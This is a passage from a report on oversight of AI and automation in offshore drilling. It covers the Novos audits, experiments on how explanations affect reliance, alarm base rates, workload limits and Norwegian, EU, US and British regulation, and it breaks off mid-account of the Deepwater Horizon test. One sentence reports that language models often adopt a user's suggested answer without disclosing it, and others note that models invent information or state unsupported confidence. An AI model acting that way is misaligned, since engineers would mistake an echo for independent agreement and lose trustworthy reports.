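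KCA Deutag identified the drillers' workload as a possible cause of mistakes but cancelled an analysis of human factors and gave no guidance on how long someone should stay at the controls. Several people felt that the suppliers were still developing the product while the crew used it, which drew attention away from drilling. The training courses took place before Novos was finished, and the material didn't match the system the crew later used. Training aboard was mostly help with individual problems, and no standard defined when a driller had learned enough. Skills also faded during long gaps between jobs that used the software.

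The audit shows how a company can make people responsible for intervening without giving them the displays, knowledge and practice to do it. A language-model agent with its own screen and alarms could add to this problem. The audit can't show whether drillers would believe a fluent but wrong recommendation, because Novos is drilling automation and doesn't write arguments for a mud weight. The inspectors were looking for breaches of the regulations, which included Equinor's failure to qualify the technology properly, and they didn't count how many faults the crew caught or missed.

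Some of these weaknesses were still present in January 2026, when Havtil (2026) audited Johan Sverdrup, another Equinor field. In the central control room, new alarms arrived too fast for people to process, in both normal and critical situations. Operators there run the processing platforms rather than the drilling, but Havtil also found inadequate analyses of the working environment in the driller's cabin and listed training in Novos as a point for improvement.

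### An AI assistant during an alarm flood

An experiment in a simulated formaldehyde plant comes closer to measuring whether an AI assistant helps people at the controls. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, deal with three faults. One group had a basic alarm system and paper procedures. A second had prioritized alarms. A third had prioritized alarms and on-screen procedures, and a fourth had both of these plus an AI assistant that detected faults early, warned of their consequences and listed the steps to recover.

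Two of the faults affected the pressure in a storage tank and set off relatively few alarms. Compared with people who had only the on-screen procedures, those with the assistant reacted to these faults faster, recovered sooner and had fewer alarms to deal with, but their error rates were not significantly lower.

In the hardest case, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor, and alarms flooded the screen. People using the assistant acknowledged more alarms, but their results did not otherwise differ significantly. Prioritizing the alarms did help, as fewer people let the reactor reach its upper temperature alarm than with the basic system.

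Each group had only 21 to 23 people in the final analysis, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. It still suggests that an operator with too many alarms should deal with those before adding an agent. Amazu and colleagues measured how well people use good advice but didn't test whether they reject the assistant's advice when it is wrong.

### How much explanations help

Researchers have studied explanations in many other settings. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined experiments from 27 articles in which people chose between fixed options. People who received AI advice with explanations scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people with no help. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with advice and explanations would score higher than about 70 percent of those working alone.

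Most of that gain came from the advice. People who also received explanations scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than people who received the same kind of advice without them, so the average person with explanations would beat about 54 percent of those without. This comparison included 7,706 participants. When Haag left out the studies with a high risk of bias, the difference fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The effects of feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples of similar cases didn't differ significantly from one another.

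These scores measure overall accuracy, which can improve even as people catch fewer mistakes. In the invented example below, an agent gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 10 of which are wrong.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 72 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 78 |
| With explanations | 81 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 84 |

Explanations raise accuracy from 78 to 84 percent because people accept more of the good advice, but they also accept seven wrong recommendations instead of four. If those seven concern well control, the operator has made its wells more dangerous despite the higher accuracy.

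In 2021, Bansal and colleagues reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer, whether or not it was right.

Written explanations may be especially persuasive, which matters for language-model agents. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with AI support. Written explanations led them to rely too much on the AI. The most useful explanations combined words with a heatmap, which highlights the parts of the image that influenced the model. When the AI was right but its explanation contained many errors, the explanation did harm.

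A bad explanation can also affect people after the task is over. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), some of the 160 participants received correct advice with incorrect explanations. They picked up flawed reasoning and understood the task less well afterwards. Similarly, an engineer might accept a correct mud weight from an agent that always attributes rising gas to pore pressure, then repeat that reasoning on a well where faster drilling is the cause.

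Purchasing has a similar risk. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment in which people screened ideas with AI advice. Written explanations made them particularly likely to follow recommendations to reject ideas, even ones an expert panel thought should have advanced. If casing buyers behave the same way, a fluent explanation could lead them to disqualify a sound bid. They might never learn of the mistake, because they wouldn't see how that supplier would have performed.

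Other experiments have found clear benefits from explanations. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that heatmaps cut experts' median error rate in a manufacturing task to a fifth of the rate with unexplained advice. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology*, asked 4,302 members of the public to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal and found that explanations improved their performance.

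Heatmaps probably succeeded in manufacturing because they make the advice easier to check. If the software highlights part of a product, the inspector can look there for a defect. A drilling agent could similarly link its pore pressure estimate to the original pressure test. A paragraph saying that regional geology supports 12.5 pounds per gallon adds reading without giving the engineer anything to check.

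### Learning when the software is wrong

An operator also needs to know whether an engineer and an agent do better together than either does alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 74 studies and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. For instance, an engineer can lower the combined accuracy by overruling a more accurate model.

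Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analyzed the same studies and interpreted them more hopefully. In a typical study, people made about 30 decisions in one session, had no practice and never found out which of their answers were right. They therefore had little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

In experiments that provided explanations but no feedback on outcomes, the person and the AI together scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they scored 0.30 above, but the uncertainty range, −0.18 to 0.48, includes no benefit. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any feedback, and none compared the same task with and without it, so feedback may not be the cause of the difference, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge.

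If they are right, explanations should be more useful for some drilling decisions than for others. A driller who checks for flow after a kick alarm usually learns within minutes whether the alarm was real. Engineers and buyers seldom get such quick or clear feedback. The operator could provide it by having them work through finished wells and old purchases with known outcomes.

### Trust can rise without better decisions

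Many studies of explanations measure whether people trust the system. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, which means explainability accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in trust (0.196 squared). Two-thirds of the studies measured trust with surveys or questionnaires. Survey answers can't show whether participants made better decisions, and greater trust in a faulty agent is dangerous.

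Explanations also take time and attention. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review that covers 20 papers on explanations, reports that explanations increased trust and reliance in several studies but slowed people down or added to their mental load in others, particularly when a system gave several types at once. A driller facing a possible kick can't absorb that delay or extra effort the way an engineer with a few hours can.

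Tests of petroleum software often focus on the system's own performance. *Intelligent Reservoir Decision Support* (Mahjour and Mahjour, 2025) reports that a system built on three language models characterized oil and gas reservoirs with 94.2 percent accuracy across 15 sites, with no reportable high-risk incidents. If that figure is the share of answers that were right, about one in 17 was wrong. The lack of incidents could mean that engineers caught the wrong answers, or that those answers did no harm. To find out, someone would have to count how many wrong answers the engineers accepted, not just ask whether the system made them more confident.

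### When 9 percent of alarms are real

In the earlier example of a kick alarm, only one warning in 12 was real, even though kicks were unrealistically common. Suppose kicks are ten times rarer, starting once every 1,000 monitored hours, and the alarm is better. It detects 95 percent of kicks and has a 1 percent chance of sounding falsely in any hour without one. In 100,000 hours:

- There are 100 kicks, and the alarm detects 95 of them.
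- There are 99,900 hours without a kick, and the alarm sounds falsely in 999 of them.
- The share of real alarms is 95 ÷ (95 + 999), or about 9 percent.

A driller who hears that the alarm is "95 percent accurate" might expect nearly every warning to be real, and might then decide after ten false alarms in a row that the system is broken. Both reactions are mistaken, because the alarm is working as specified.

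Catching more kicks would hardly raise the share of warnings that are real. Even if the alarm caught every kick, only 100 of its 1,099 warnings would be real. To make half of the warnings real, the supplier would have to cut the false alarm rate by about nine-tenths, to 0.095 percent an hour.

Responding to every alarm is still worthwhile. If each check for flow takes 15 minutes, the roughly 10.5 false alarms for every real one take up about 2.6 hours of rig time. At $1 million a day, that is about $110,000 for each kick detected, which is small compared with the cost of a blowout. But this works only if the driller keeps checking. A driller who ignores half the alarms at random would respond to fewer than 48 of the 100 kicks.

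The operator could require two alarms to agree before the warning sounds. If each has the same error rates and they fail independently, both would sound for about 90 kicks and in only 10 hours without a kick, so 90 percent of warnings would be real. But the pair would miss about 10 kicks instead of five, and if both alarms use the same flow sensor, they could be wrong at the same time. It might be better to let either alarm prompt a quick check and to treat both sounding as grounds for closing the well at once.

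### Showing the uncertainty

If people accept wrong advice because it looks certain, the software could show a range instead of a single figure. Highlighting any part of the range where the recommendation fails would be more useful than a general confidence score.

There is some evidence for this approach in medicine. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, identifies 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. The factors that influenced this match included confidence signals, good explanations and feedback on performance, so the separate effect of confidence signals is unclear. Vaccaro and colleagues found that displaying the AI's confidence did not by itself make people and AI together perform better than the stronger of the two alone.

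The displayed figure also has to be reliable. An operator can check a statistical model's ranges against later measurements. The operator should be more suspicious of a language model that writes "I am 90 percent sure", because the model generates that figure as text and may have no record of being right that often. For the kick alarm, the operator could tell drillers that about one warning in 11 or 12 is real. This may stop them from dismissing the system as broken, but it could also encourage them to ignore the warnings, so the display should give the required check along with the odds.

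### Deciding before the advice appears

An engineer who has already worked out a mud weight can compare it with the agent's answer, so an operator could ask engineers to record their own choice before the agent shows its recommendation. These records would also let the operator measure over-reliance, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines as switching from a correct first decision to the AI's wrong one. The opposite mistake is keeping a wrong first decision when the AI is right.

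If an engineer first chooses 12.3, which is correct, and then changes to the agent's incorrect 12.5, the record shows over-reliance. If the engineer chooses 12.5 independently, nobody can know whether the agent had any influence. Without the first answer, an auditor can't tell these cases apart, because both records show only that the engineer approved 12.5.

The evidence that this step prevents mistakes is weaker. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews experiments on how well people judge when to follow AI advice. Twenty had people decide in more than one step, and four showed the advice from the start. Of the measures tested in these experiments, seven improved reliance, five made it worse and six had no clear effect. People therefore often misjudged when to follow the AI, even when they decided in stages. The experiments may also make people look more careful than they are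 at work, where the recommendation is usually on the screen before they have thought about the problem.

Deciding first takes time, so it suits engineers and buyers better than drillers dealing with a flowing well. Engineers who had to do it for every small adjustment might start entering numbers without thinking, so the operator could reserve it for decisions that are hard to reverse. The software should also hide the engineer's answer from the agent, because Young's experiments showed that language models often follow a user's suggestion without disclosing it. Otherwise the engineer might mistake a repetition of their own answer for independent agreement.

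### Practising with a system that fails

The Askepott's crew got little practice recognizing and handling the software's failures. Operators could provide this practice in a simulator by freezing a gas sensor, giving the agent an outdated pressure test or making the drilling software stop without warning. The crew would then have to find the problem, take over and return safely to automatic mode.

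*Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for teaching people how a system fails. The task changed while people worked on it, so it resembles drilling more closely than sorting X-rays does. The results of Berger and colleagues also provide some support for this teaching, since a simulator can tell people immediately whether they were right to accept the advice.

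Instructors can create only the failures they have thought of. They also need to check the explanations they use, because participants in *Don't be Fooled* learned bad reasoning from incorrect explanations. Skills fade between jobs, and a software update can make old training misleading, so the operator would need to repeat the exercises after long gaps and whenever a system change affects the crew.

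The share of planted errors also matters, because if half the recommendations in training are wrong, drillers may learn to reject advice that is usually right on a real well. A fair test must include many good recommendations and score drillers on both kinds. It also needs more cases than one exercise can provide. A driller who catches all of 20 planted errors could still miss up to 14 percent of such errors, by the formula used earlier for software. Drillers who know they are being tested are also likely to be more alert than usual.

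### Limiting how many rigs one engineer supervises

Even a well-trained engineer needs time to check a recommendation. ADNOC says its engineers can now support two to three times more rigs, and other operators will be tempted to aim for similar savings. No direct experiment has established how many rigs one engineer can safely supervise, but if working hours stay the same, doubling the number of rigs halves the average time available for each.

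If each rig produces two recommendations an hour and each takes five minutes to check, an engineer covering three rigs will spend 30 minutes of every hour checking. If the recommendations arrive at random times, about half will come while the engineer is still busy with another. Six rigs would take up the whole hour, leaving no time for phone calls, breaks or a recommendation that needs a closer look. With nine rigs, the engineer would have to finish each check in three minutes and 20 seconds to keep up. The approval log would look the same whether the engineer had checked the fracture limit or only clicked "accept".

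Indirect evidence suggests that this pressure leads to mistakes. The healthcare review reports over-reliance in some studies where time pressure influenced decisions, and inspectors on the Askepott found that the contractor had not followed up on the risks of a heavy workload. But a low limit costs more, and an engineer who watches one quiet well for 12 hours may lose concentration. Amazu and colleagues warn that long periods of monitoring can leave people out of touch with a process just when they have to take over.

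Reducing unnecessary alarms may help more than reducing the number of rigs, as it did in the simulated plant. A limit on each engineer's workload also works better if it is based on the number of checks, including those in the busiest hour, rather than wells, because one well with a 0.6-pound gap between its pressure limits can require more attention than several easy ones. The operator could plant known errors in the recommendations for simulated wells, increase the number of wells until engineers begin to miss more of them, and set the limit below that point. It should repeat the test during a kick on one of the wells, when the engineer has the least time to look at the others.

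## What safety regulators require

Some countries legally require operators to test AI agents and train the people who use them. The best evidence of how such laws work in practice comes from Norway, where the offshore regulator has issued three orders over automated drilling since 2022, all under rules that don't mention AI.

### Norway's duty to qualify new technology

The main rule is Havtil's *§ 9 Qualification and use of new technology and new methods*, whose wording hasn't changed since January 2011. It requires companies that use new technology to carry out what engineers call technology qualification. The company must first draw up criteria for developing, testing and using the technology. The criteria must represent the real conditions of use, and the technology must fit in with solutions the industry already accepts. The company must then demonstrate that the technology can meet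 the safety requirements.

Havtil's guidance to the rule defines "new technology" broadly to include analysis tools and known products used in a new way. An agent that only recommends a mud weight would probably count as an analysis tool, so an operator couldn't avoid the duty by leaving the final decision to an engineer. Havtil asks for objective proof that the technology suits its intended use, and accepts a method published by DNV for obtaining it.

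To qualify the mud-weight agent, an operator might decide in advance how often its recommendations may exceed the fracture limit, which rock formations the tests must include, and what the agent must do if a gas sensor freezes. It would then have to test the agent against those criteria. The rule doesn't require anyone to explain how the model arrives at 12.5.

### How Novos became compulsory before it was ready

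The poor displays and neglected alarms on the Askepott followed several years of decisions onshore. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway found that Equinor's rig contracts had required contractors to install Novos before Equinor had qualified the software. The requirement applied to Odfjell and Transocean in 2018, Valaris in 2019 and Maersk in 2020. Equinor initially treated Novos as an upgrade, and began qualifying it two months after signing the purchase contract.

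Equinor's qualification plan described Novos as proven technology that had completed its first use. The evidence was a June 2019 factory test of the system intended for the Johan Sverdrup field, and the existence of manuals and installation procedures. Nobody had installed or used Novos on Johan Sverdrup before Equinor extended it to other rigs. Equinor also planned to evaluate the software on three mobile rigs before installing it everywhere, but skipped the evaluations. At least eight facilities had the software by the time of the audit.

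The tests Equinor did carry out mostly checked whether the equipment worked and the systems could communicate. Equinor said users had taken part, but couldn't point to any criteria for how people would operate the software. DNV had reported problems with the displays in 2019. KCA Deutag recorded them, then closed the matter after the supplier promised to fix them in later updates. KCA Deutag also relied on the supplier's own analysis of the controls, which it had not been able to read.

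In its June 2022 order, Petroleum Safety Authority Norway (2022) gave Equinor until May 1, 2023 to draw up proper criteria and demonstrate that Novos met the requirements. Equinor had to take other measures by October 1, 2022 to keep drilling safe in the meantime. The regulator didn't order Equinor to switch Novos off.

### The second order, and a deadline with no public outcome

More than two years after the 2023 deadline, Equinor had not completed the qualification. Havtil (2025) held three meetings with the company in 2023 and repeatedly asked it to clarify its criteria. The regulator then learned through other inspections that Novos was spreading to more rigs. In September 2025, Equinor told Havtil that it had kept Novos at level 4 ("ready for first use") on its technology readiness scale, which meant the qualification had not advanced since the audit.

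Havtil called the expansion a serious breach of the regulations. On December 19, 2025, it ordered Equinor to show that Novos could meet the requirements before using it on any more facilities, and set a deadline of June 1, 2026. The order is binding, although Equinor had three weeks to appeal to the energy ministry. It limited the spread of the risk but did not remove it, because rigs that already had Novos could keep using it.

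Havtil's public notice of the order still listed no outcome in August 2026, two months after the deadline, and neither Equinor nor Havtil has announced one since. Equinor may have completed the qualification, obtained more time or stopped installing the software. The order required Equinor to notify Havtil but did not require it to inform the public.

The backlog could grow. Offshore magazine's *AI helping Equinor speed up seismic interpretation, well planning* (2026) reported both the order and Equinor's announcement that it had identified more than 100 new uses for AI. Many of these may have little effect on safety, but Equinor will have to decide which ones it needs to qualify.

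### Why Vår Energi thought it could skip the tests

In December 2025, Havtil audited another operator, Vår Energi, which was introducing automated drilling on contracted rigs. Vår Energi regarded Novos and Sekal's drilling software, Drilltronics, as proven because the industry had used them since 2017. According to Havtil, the company relied on the suppliers' own assessments and on good experience elsewhere, and concluded that neither system needed qualification.

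Much of the industry's experience with Novos came from rigs where its qualification was incomplete. Equinor still rated it "ready for first use" when Vår Energi counted that experience as proof.

Vår Energi accepted that three other drilling technologies did need qualification. It had no process for this, so it used its management-of-change procedure, which is meant for changes to equipment or working methods. Havtil found that this procedure wasn't designed to set qualification criteria, either for a single technology or for several working together. Vår Energi cited DNV's method but couldn't produce the specific criteria it requires. It also couldn't explain how it would qualify the combined systems beyond the usual tests at installation.

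In February 2026, Havtil (2026) ordered Vår Energi to set representative criteria and demonstrate that the technologies met the requirements before using them. The company had two weeks to present a binding plan. This order came earlier in the process than the orders to Equinor, while Vår Energi could still correct the problem without removing software from a working rig.

### What Havtil's letter adds for AI

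None of these orders concerned a language-model agent. Havtil has since set out, in a letter to the companies it supervises, how the existing rules apply to AI. The letter creates no new regulations, but it shows what inspectors are likely to look for:

- **Records:** The company should have documentation of the system's data, training, testing and validation, and make it available for audits and investigations.
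- **Tests:** The test criteria should cover faults and accidents as well as normal operation, and should measure how people and the software perform together.
- **Explanations:** The screen should present correct information, communicate the system's limits and uncertainty, and provide transparency and explainability.
- **People:** There should be enough competent staff to monitor and control safety-related AI at all times, and they need training and drills.

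The rules also require some safety systems, such as emergency shutdown, to work independently of other systems, and Havtil says this still applies when the safety systems contain AI. An operator therefore couldn't let the same agent run the drilling process and decide whether to shut it down. Maintenance has to cover the data as well as the software. Employees' representatives must have a chance to take part when AI changes how people work.

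Havtil writes in the letter that there is only a limited basis for deciding how to use AI safely in safety-related systems, and that it often meets decision-makers who know little about how the rules apply. It concludes that companies should follow the precautionary principle. When little evidence supports using an agent, that would mean limiting what the agent can do until there is better evidence.

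### Does the EU AI Act apply to a drilling rig?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 probably leaves out most drilling and purchasing agents. It places its main safety duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that the EU laws listed in Annex I cover and that an outside body must assess. Or it can have one of the uses listed in Annex III. The Commission stresses that its guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

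The Act also applies only to software that counts as AI. Its introduction excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so the Act may not cover software like Novos. The Norwegian duty applies whether or not Novos is AI.

The most relevant product laws cover machinery, pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. All three exclude mobile offshore units (rigs that move between locations) and the equipment installed on them. The pressure equipment law also excludes blowout preventers and other well-control equipment. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* explains that the AI Act doesn't extend product laws to products they don't already cover. Adding AI to the drilling controls of a mobile rig such as the Askepott would therefore not make those controls high-risk through these product laws.

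On a fixed platform, by contrast, a machine-learning system that stops a pipe-handling robot from hitting people could be a safety component under machinery law. From January 2027, that law will require an outside assessment for certain self-evolving safety systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) directs the Commission to add specific AI requirements to the machinery law. Until the Commission does, manufacturers may use standards developed for the AI Act to show that they comply, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

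Annex III of the AI Act defines critical infrastructure narrowly. AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* lists safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or "the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity". The list includes gas but not oil, and EU gas law treats production and supply as separate activities, defining supply as selling gas to customers. The AI Act doesn't define "supply", so a court could read it more broadly. However, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the Commission's draft as keeping this category narrow.

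The 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of "safety component" further. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that only assist users, automate work or optimize performance don't count. Careful marketing could therefore keep some software out of the high-risk class. On an installation where the Act applies, software advertised as reducing kicks may be high-risk, while similar software sold to speed up drilling may not be. Having an engineer approve each recommendation doesn't change the classification, because the Commission looks at the system's intended purpose, as Cuatrecasas notes.

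On this reading, the likely results are as follows.

| System | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Novos on a mobile rig | No | It mostly follows fixed rules, and the product laws exclude mobile rigs |
| Agent advising on mud weight in an oil well | Probably not | Annex III doesn't mention oil production |
| Machine learning that keeps a robot away from people on a fixed platform | Possibly | Machinery law may require an outside assessment |
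| AI that detects dangerous pressure in a gas supply network | Probably | It protects the supply of gas |
| Agent ranking casing bids | No | Annex III doesn't include purchasing from companies |
| Software that rates individual drillers | Probably | Annex III includes monitoring and evaluating workers |

### What the AI Act would require, and when

For high-risk systems, Article 12 requires the software to log events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and monitor the system after release. Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, limits and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could be dangerous. The people using the system must be able to interpret its output. The instructions must also describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable", so Article 13 doesn't guarantee a reason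 for every recommendation.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it, recognize their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it in a safe state. On a rig, stopping may be dangerous. In the earlier example, mud of 12.0 pounds per gallon holds back a pore pressure of 12.2 only while the pumps run. A stop button that shut off the pumps along with the software could let fluid into the well. The designer would have to find a safe way to return control of the pumps to the driller.

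Article 26 applies to the company that uses the system, which here would usually be the operator or the drilling contractor. It has to:

- follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- monitor the system and suspend its use if it may present a serious risk
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law says otherwise
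- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work

Six months is far too short for records about casing.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. It covers only the systems listed in Annex III, excluding critical infrastructure, so it doesn't apply to systems that are high-risk only under the machinery rules. A driller could therefore have a right to know how AI software contributed to a decision about their job, but no right under Article 86 to know why an agent recommended a mud weight that endangered their life.

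Companies that breach these duties will face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, but most of the duties don't apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the amendment delaying them took effect on July 27, 2026. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for systems under the product laws. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. Apart from systems used by public authorities, a high-risk system already in use by the relevant date stays outside the Act unless its design later changes significantly. For an agent, it will be hard to decide whether replacing the underlying language model counts as such a change.

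Norway is outside the EU and would apply the AI Act through the European Economic Area agreement. The Norwegian government has long maintained that this agreement doesn't cover its continental shelf, where the offshore fields are. The Act may therefore never apply directly to a Norwegian rig, and Havtil's existing rules would remain the main protection there.

### Managing change in US waters

After Macondo, the United States required offshore operators in federal waters to run a safety and environmental management system. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) enforces these rules, which don't mention AI. Before an operator changes equipment, operating procedures or operating conditions, it must record the technical reason, assess the effect on safety and get management approval. It must also inform and train the affected workers, including contractors, before the change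 takes effect. The operator keeps these records for two years, and accredited auditors examine the whole system at least every three years.

An agent that changes how the crew chooses mud weights would normally go through this process. The rule exempts equivalent replacements, and a vendor might present a new model version as equivalent even if it gives different recommendations. The operator should therefore compare the two versions before relying on the exemption.

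Havtil found Vår Energi's management-of-change procedure inadequate for qualifying technology. Such a procedure can show who approved a system and which hazards they considered, but it doesn't by itself establish how the system must perform to be approved.

Under the well-control rules BSEE adopted in 2016 and revised in 2019, the planned mud weight must be above the pore pressure and normally at least half a pound per gallon below the weight at which the weakest exposed rock would crack. In the earlier example, the rock cracks at 12.8 pounds per gallon, so the limit is 12.3 and the agent's 12.5 fails. An operator can ask for a smaller margin if it submits evidence to support it. If the crew can't maintain the approved margin, it must stop drilling and fix the problem. An inspector can enforce these rules without knowing anything about the agent.

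These rules cover only offshore work in federal waters. Most US wells are on land, where the main federal process-safety standard exempts drilling. Onshore operators still have general duties to protect their workers, and states regulate wells, but operators don't have to follow the offshore procedure for managing change.

### What nine security agencies advise

In December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies published guidance on AI in operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance isn't binding and covers critical infrastructure in general, but it is more specific about language models than any of the binding rules on drilling.

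The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment, because the models can be unreliable and invent information. This doesn't rule out an agent that helps an engineer. The agencies suggest putting recommendations from systems that only advise through the company's normal process for approving changes. They also want companies to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a person involved, since problems can escalate before anyone notices.

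In their guidance, the agencies ask operators to request clear documentation of how the AI reaches its decisions. They consider this transparency critical for safety and compliance, but say it is an open question whether today's explanation tools are good enough for operational technology. They therefore also recommend checks that don't depend on an explanation, such as training staff to compare the AI's output with other sensors. They say companies should know the system's error rates and set performance limits below which it hands over to conventional automation.

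The agencies recommend logging the AI's inputs, outputs and times, and giving it its own identity in the logs so that investigators can distinguish its actions from those of people and other machines. Vendors should disclose signs that their AI could give improper advice, and customers should be able to switch AI features off. Testing should start on equipment that isn't connected to live operations.

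The agencies state, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." The experiments on over-reliance suggest that a person's approval may not be a sufficient safeguard.

The guidance also shows how easily an assessment can miss the main danger. In its fictional example, a company uses AI to predict when a generator will fail, and the only risk listed is replacing equipment too early. On a rig, a failure the AI didn't predict could be much worse, for example if a pump stops during a kick.

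### Britain's independent examiners

Britain requires a safety case before an offshore installation operates. This document identifies what could cause a major accident and demonstrates how the company controls those risks. A drilling rig's owner must prepare one, and the rig can't operate in British waters until the regulator accepts it. Important changes require a revised safety case, which the regulator must also accept, so an AI agent that changed how the crew handles kicks might need approval in advance. The company first judges whether a change is important enough to require a revision.

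The 2015 regulations explicitly include computer programs among the parts of an installation that can be critical to safety. A program qualifies if its failure could contribute substantially to a major accident, or if one of its purposes is to prevent such an accident. An AI kick alarm would probably meet this test. If so, a competent person independent of the people responsible for the system would have to verify that it is suitable and stays in good condition.

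The company responsible for a well must also have an independent, competent person examine the well's design and construction. The examiner can work for the same company, but not in a role that would compromise their objectivity. An examiner could check the mud-weight recommendation by repeating the density calculation, but this check is much less useful if the examiner gets the inputs from the same agent the engineers did.

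The well operator must also report to the regulator during the work, normally every week, and include the current density of the drilling fluid. The regulator can learn from the report what density the crew used, but not whether an agent recommended it.

All these regimes, binding or not, give more weight to records, tests and competent people than to explanations of a model.

| Regime | Explanation | Record | Test | Competent human | Binding? |
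|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | On the user's screen, as Havtil interprets the rules | Data, training and validation | Qualification in representative conditions | Yes, with drills | Yes, but the AI letter is guidance |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Enough information to interpret the output | Automatic logs | Accuracy and robustness | Yes, with authority to intervene | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
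| US offshore rules | Reasons for a change, not for a model's output | Changes and approvals | Hazard analysis, mud-weight margin and audits | Yes, with training | Yes, in federal waters |
| Joint agency guidance | Operators should request it | Inputs, outputs and times | Off the live system first | Yes | No |
| Britain | A safety argument for the installation | Safety case and examination records | Independent verification and examination | Yes, including an independent one | Yes |

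### Does AI need rules of its own?

The case for technology-neutral rules is that they apply to a hazard whatever its source. A kick is equally dangerous whether the bad advice came from a person, a fixed rule or a language model. Havtil could act against Novos without deciding whether it was AI, and a vendor can't avoid the Norwegian rules by describing a safety tool as a productivity tool. The rules were also ready when the technology arrived, whereas the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI by 12 to 16 months, partly because the technical standards weren't finished.

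However, neutral rules leave many decisions to the company. Equinor treated Novos as an upgrade and Vår Energi treated it as proven, so neither carried out the tests that the rule requires for new technology. Section 9 doesn't specify how many trials a language-model agent needs, which activity records the operator must keep, or when a new model version requires another qualification. It also didn't ensure that Havtil heard about each new installation of Novos, and the regulator found out through other inspections.

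Some of these failures were in enforcement, and a special AI law could have the same problem. Havtil easily identified the breach in 2022 but didn't stop the software from spreading over the next three years. A more detailed rule would have helped only if it had led the regulator to act sooner, for example by requiring Equinor to report every new installation.

The better argument for AI-specific rules is that a vendor can replace the model behind an agent overnight, while ordinary equipment usually stays the same after it passes its tests. Regulators could handle this within existing rules. Havtil's guidance already treats a known product used in a new way as new technology. Havtil could add that a new model version needs fresh testing before it advises on a live well, and require operators to keep a complete activity record for each version.

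## Who is liable and what evidence courts can demand

Safety regulators can act before anyone gets hurt, but courts deciding who pays after an accident have to work out who knew what from the surviving evidence. The Deepwater Horizon case didn't involve AI, but much of it depended on a pressure reading that experienced people explained away.

### How a failed test passed

By April 20, 2010, the crew had lined the Macondo well with casing and cemented it, and was preparing to leave it temporarily. First the crew had to check that the casing and cement could hold back oil and gas without heavy mud. In a negative pressure test, the crew replaces some of the mud with lighter seawater, so that the pressure in the well falls below that in the rock, and then releases any leftover pressure. The well passes only if the pressure then stays at zero and nothing flows out.

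The US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana found in its *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014) that the test took three hours because the readings made no sense. The crew started by watching the drill pipe. When the readings looked wrong, BP's well site leaders moved the test to the kill line, a separate pipe between the rig and the blowout preventer. Nothing flowed from the kill line for 30 minutes, but the drill pipe still showed 1,400 pounds per square inch. Both pipes led into the same well, so the readings should have agreed. The court found that a thick material had probably clogged the kill line. BP had this material left over from an earlier problem and had pumped it into the well to save time and money.

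The people on the rig attributed the 1,400 psi reading to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud above the closed preventer supposedly pressed on its rubber seal and squeezed the fluid below. No witness at the trial had heard of this effect as a reason to pass the test. Five days after the blowout, a BP well site leader sent colleagues a detailed written explanation of it, and a BP vice president replied with more than 500 question marks.

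The well site leaders declared the test a success at 7:55 p.m., and the Transocean crew agreed. The crew went on replacing mud with seawater, and oil and gas began entering the well at about 8:52. The first explosion came at 9:49.

### How the court reconstructed the evening

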